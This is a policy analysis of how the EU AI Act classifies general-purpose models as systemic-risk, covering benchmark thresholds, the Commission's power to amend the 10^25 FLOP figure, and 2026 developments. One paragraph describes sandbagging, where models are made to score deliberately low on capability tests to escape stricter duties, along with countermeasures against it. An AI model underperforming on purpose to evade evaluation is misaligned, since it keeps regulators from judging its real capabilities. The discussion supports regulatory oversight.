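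Providers would not have to run every test. A model scoring below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing. Of the rest, only models scoring at least 40 percent on GPQA-diamond and 45 percent on MATH level 5 would take the remaining tests. These percentages are illustrative and would have to change with the reference model, the model whose score sets the line for high-impact capabilities. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, for instance, scored 37.7 percent on MATH level 5, below the 45 percent threshold.

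A provider that wants to avoid the stricter duties has a reason to make its model do badly on tests, which is called sandbagging. The study specifies how to run each question-and-answer test and would forbid providers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the result. Statistical checks or whistleblowers might expose violations, and the regulator could use hidden test questions. If the regulator got a much better result using the provider's stated methods, the regulator's result would be used. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect providers to avoid low scores because customers read them as a sign of a poor model. They concede that providers can more easily lower their scores on the agent tests, where the result depends partly on the tools and software around the model.

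### The choice of reference model

The formula ranks models, but the reference model determines how many qualify. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o purely as an illustration and leave the real choice to the enforcement authority. Their results show how much depends on it:

| Reference model | Release | Score | Models that qualify, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.49 | 14 |
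| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.99 | 9 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 2.79 | 2 |

All three models were released within seven months. The study recommends placing the line between the weakest model in the "most advanced" group and the strongest model outside it, which assumes that somebody has already decided which models belong in the group. The method gives the Commission a consistent way to apply its chosen cutoff, but doesn't resolve the objection about circularity.

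Even with a reference model in place, the benchmark test and the compute presumption can disagree. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so the presumption doesn't apply to it, but it scores 1.83 on the benchmark test, well above the cutoff set by GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the threshold, so the presumption applies, but its score of 0.52 is below the cutoff.

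The choice of benchmarks matters here too. Llama 3.1 405B scores 129.0 on the ECI, practically the same as GPT-4o, so its provider's argument could fail on this index even though it would succeed on the other.

Newer models also show that a more capable model can be further behind the most advanced model of its time. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, was trained with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was trained with 3.3 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores about 150 on the ECI, compared with 142 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it was about 12 points behind the leader at release, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within a point.

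### How reliable the score is

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how changes to the data affect the ranking. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.97 when they added random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and 0.91 with a standard deviation of 5 points. Removing any one benchmark gave a tau between 0.91 and 0.93, and removing two gave between 0.80 and 0.88. When they removed 20 of the 33 models at random, tau averaged 0.98.

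A tau of 0.91 means that 23 of the 528 pairs of models switched order. The ranking is stable overall, but classification depends on the few models near the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o. It would have matched GPT-4o with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond, a difference smaller than the smallest error in the robustness tests.

The underlying data also has serious faults. DeepSeek-R1 came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it could answer, although it is well ahead of both DeepSeek-V3 and o1-preview on the ECI. The study warns that there may be other such cases and says that a few missing results were estimated. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has a suspicious score of 73.3 percent on MATH level 5, slightly higher than o1-preview's. Faulty entries like these also affect the averages and weights in the formula. The study presents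 the example only as a proof of concept and says that a real version would need much more careful testing.

The table shows the state of the field in early 2025, and at least some of its benchmarks no longer distinguish the best models. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought HumanEval was plausibly saturated by May 2025. MATH level 5 is almost certainly saturated too. o3-mini had already reached 95 percent on it, and the newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a far more difficult mathematics benchmark. MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond are probably close to saturation, although mislabelled questions may keep scores from coming within a point of 100 percent. A perfect result on all four tests would give a score of 4.90, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably have similar scores near the top of the scale.

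Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November 2026. That is about 45 points above GPT-4o and 38 above o1-preview. In July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 as more realistic reference models, but both are now more than 30 points behind the leader. A threshold set at either model's score would include dozens of models, among them OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 Nano.

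The study recommends revising the benchmarks, thresholds and testing instructions every six months to keep up with the frontier. Older models would then drop out as the threshold rose, an outcome that Hacker and colleagues criticise. Six months may also be too long. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about seven points between revisions. GPT-4o and o1-preview are also about seven points apart, a difference that reduces the number of qualifying models in the study's table from nine to two.

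## The Commission's power to change the threshold

The compute presumption stays at 10^25 FLOP until it is amended, although the most advanced models change every few months. Article 51(3) gives the Commission the task of changing the figure by delegated act, a measure that amends or supplements non-essential parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. Experts disagree about whether the figure should go up or down, and the Commission had not changed it by early December 2026.

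### What Article 51(3) allows

Under the AI Act text on the European Commission's website, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds in Article 51(1) and (2) and to supplement benchmarks and indicators. It must do so "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art".

"Shall" makes this a duty, but "when necessary" leaves the Commission to judge when the duty arises. Article 51(3) sets no deadline or interval for reviews. By contrast, a 2026 amendment on high-risk AI systems, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires the Commission to adopt certain delegated acts by 2 August 2027. The European Parliament or a member state could in theory sue the Commission for failing to update the threshold, but it would have to show that an update was necessary, which would be hard while experts disagree about whether the threshold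 should go up or down.

The article gives two examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", and they support opposite changes. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes each operation cheaper without reducing the number needed. More developers can then afford to exceed the threshold, so it would have to rise to keep the number of models above it small.

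The Commission may amend the thresholds "listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", but only paragraph 2 contains a number. Perhaps the drafters expected the Commission to add numbers to paragraph 1 later, by choosing benchmarks and setting a passing score for each. A delegated act could do this with a method like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues propose.

It is hard to defend a broader reading of Article 51(3) that would let the Commission rewrite the capability standard itself. The EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only the non-essential elements of a law, and the standard determines who bears the Act's heaviest duties for models. Also, the definition of high-impact capabilities is in Article 3(64), which Article 51(3) doesn't refer to. The Commission can therefore make the definition easier to apply, but it can't replace the comparison with "the most advanced" models.

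The Commission has a separate power over Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation. Under Article 52(4), it may, but does not have to, adopt delegated acts "specifying and updating" those criteria. It could use this power to change the threshold of 10,000 business users, or to set the thresholds for each modality that the annex mentions but does not define.

### How a delegated act becomes law

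Under Article 97, the Commission must consult experts appointed by the member states before it adopts a delegated act. After adopting the act, it notifies the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Each has three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The act enters into force if neither objects, or sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not.

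The Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act, but they can't amend it. Under the EU treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. A government that opposes a new threshold therefore needs many allies to block it.

The Commission holds the power for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council opposes this. Either can revoke the power at any time, though acts already in force remain valid.

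The time allowed for objections matters because a threshold could be out of date by the time it takes effect. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would grow by about half in three months and more than double in six.

### Up or down?

The Commission could use the threshold to try to catch every model above a fixed level of capability, or a fixed number of the most advanced models. Both aims are reasonable, but they lead to different thresholds.

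Suppose that 10^25 FLOP is initially right for both aims because it is both the compute needed for a worrying level of capability and the size of the tenth-largest training run. Suppose also that large training runs grow fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for that level of capability by two-thirds each year, a rate chosen only for illustration.

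| Time | Threshold for the same capability | Threshold for the ten largest runs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| After 1 year | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 |
| After 2 years | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| After 3 years | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.25 × 10^27 |

After three years, the two figures differ by a factor of about 3,400. The lower figure is less than four times the 10^23 FLOP at which models start to count as general-purpose under the Guidelines, so the stricter tier would include a large share of all general-purpose models.

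The Act's relative definition supports the second aim, because a capability stops counting as high-impact once the most advanced models surpass it, even if developers can reproduce it with little compute. More efficient algorithms are therefore a weaker reason to lower the threshold than they first appear.

They become a strong argument if developers use them to reach the frontier with modest compute. The most capable models would then no longer be those with the largest training runs, and a threshold based on the largest runs would miss some of them. The table does not show this possibility because it is based on the assumption that the most advanced models keep growing.

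Erben and colleagues give two further reasons for a higher threshold. First, society may adapt to a capability, for instance by building defences against its misuse, making models that have it less dangerous. Second, regulators have limited staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began.

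The staffing argument has limits, because the Article 55 duties fall on providers and the Act does not require the Commission to test every model in the class. More models do still mean more notifications to check and more disputes to decide. But Article 51(3) ties any change to the state of the art and does not mention the regulator's workload, so the Commission would have to justify a higher threshold on technical grounds even if its main aim were to save staff time.

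### The proposal to raise it to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They think the current threshold captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that it works best when it captures only the 10 to 20 most advanced. They also recommend that the enforcement authority review the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it captures, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient algorithms have become.

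Each new figure should also allow for growth until the next review, which means about a doubling every six months if training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. Because training runs take two to six months, the study suggests publishing projected ranges for future thresholds so that a rule change does not surprise a provider halfway through a run.

The study also considers a threshold that moves automatically, for example one set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The automatic threshold would therefore be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the fixed threshold the study recommends.

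Erben and colleagues see several problems with this approach. Developers could not be sure what the threshold would be when they finished training, and a leading company could time its disclosures to move it. The rule would also ignore gains in algorithmic efficiency. If the Commission knew of the largest run only from a confidential notification, other providers could not work out the threshold. It is also unclear whether a power to "amend the thresholds" allows the Commission to replace a number with a formula. Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a dedicated body with its own technical staff.

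They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower one would cover many old models. But they accept that it might have to come down if algorithms improved faster than training compute grew, perhaps with a cutoff date to exclude older models. They also say that no threshold would work if developers kept making the same base model more capable through post-training that added very little compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of this.

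### How many models are above the line

Judging whether the 10^25 FLOP threshold captures too many models requires knowing how many meet it, and nobody outside the Commission can count them precisely. Epoch AI lists 33 models, up to mid-2025, that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and it could not rule out another 22. It counts different versions built on the same base model as one entry.

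Only 25 of the 33 models on the list have a numerical estimate, and only two of those, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26), are above 10^26. Grok 4, which came later, is a third. On these figures, the threshold that Erben and colleagues recommend would have captured far fewer than the 10 to 20 models they aimed for. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have captured between 12 and 20 models on the list, depending on how many of the eight without estimates reach it.

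These numbers are rough. When developers publish too little about a model, Epoch AI infers its training compute from its benchmark results, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Twelve of the 25 estimates are within a factor of 2.2 of 10^25. In its wider database, Epoch AI warns that its most speculative entries could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction.

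Second-hand reports from spring 2026 are no more helpful. Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* reports 12 models for April, and Tech Jack Solutions' *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* (2026) reports more than 30 for May. Both attribute their figures to Epoch AI, whose own list had already reached 33 a year earlier. The jump between the two reports probably comes from different counting methods.

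Forecasts vary even more. Across three dates up to August 2026, Erben and colleagues' projections for the number of models above 10^25 ranged from 25 to 2,007. For 10^26, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its 2027 figure was about 10 in the conservative scenario and 80 in the aggressive one. If the central forecast were right, even a 10^26 threshold would cover more than the target of 10 to 20 models within two years of the study's publication.

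### The case against raising it

New information from Anthropic makes that forecast doubtful. On 4 December 2026, co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's Chinese-language news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a 10^26 FLOP threshold alone could miss capable models.

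McCandlish was speaking about AI regulation in general. When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, it described that law's 10^26 threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers, the figure the EU already uses. McCandlish acknowledged that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The recommendation is somewhat more credible because it would increase Anthropic's own burden. He also argued that regulators should consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, not just the size of a single training run.

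The disclosure does not show that every leading model is below 10^26. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the discussion site LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replies there that the word "most" allows for the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26. If they are, the higher threshold would still catch Anthropic's strongest models but miss others that are nearly as strong.

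If the Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 floating-point operations, models trained with an amount of compute between the two could still be classified as having systemic risk on their capabilities alone. But the Commission would have to show that they qualified, probably without a notification from the provider.

Erben and colleagues reply that the threshold need not be perfect, because the Commission can designate high-impact models that fall below it. Until the Commission has shown that it can do this, keeping the threshold at 10^25 seems safer. An unnecessary classification costs a provider money, but a missed frontier model may operate without any of the Article 55 safeguards.

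### What the Commission did in 2026

In early February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of priorities for secondary legislation under the Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises a report by the news service MLex, which saw the list. The procedural regulation on enforcement was the top priority, and the Commission adopted it in July. The list also included a review of the compute threshold, but the Commission set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. It was unclear whether "de-prioritised" measures would have to wait until after 2026.

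Reviewing the figure but not the criteria is odd, because the right figure depends on what the threshold is meant to catch. The choice may simply reflect the workload before enforcement began in August.

In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for MLex that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that by April the review had produced no commitment to do so. Tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following months. Bertuzzi describes the issue as an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market while remaining predictable for companies.

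The EU's legislators could also have changed the threshold that year, when they amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The text that the Parliament approved on 16 June, contained in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), describes the changes as "targeted amendments" to deal with implementation problems. They include later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. The final regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, left Article 51 as it was, including the Commission's power to change the threshold.

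No draft delegated act on the threshold had become public by early December 2026, but the AI Office has been following relevant developments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on model capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The newsletter also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, which want the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare, including their compute use. Such checks matter whatever the level of the threshold.

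If the Commission adopted a new figure in December 2026, it would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest, or in June if the Parliament or the Council asked for more time.
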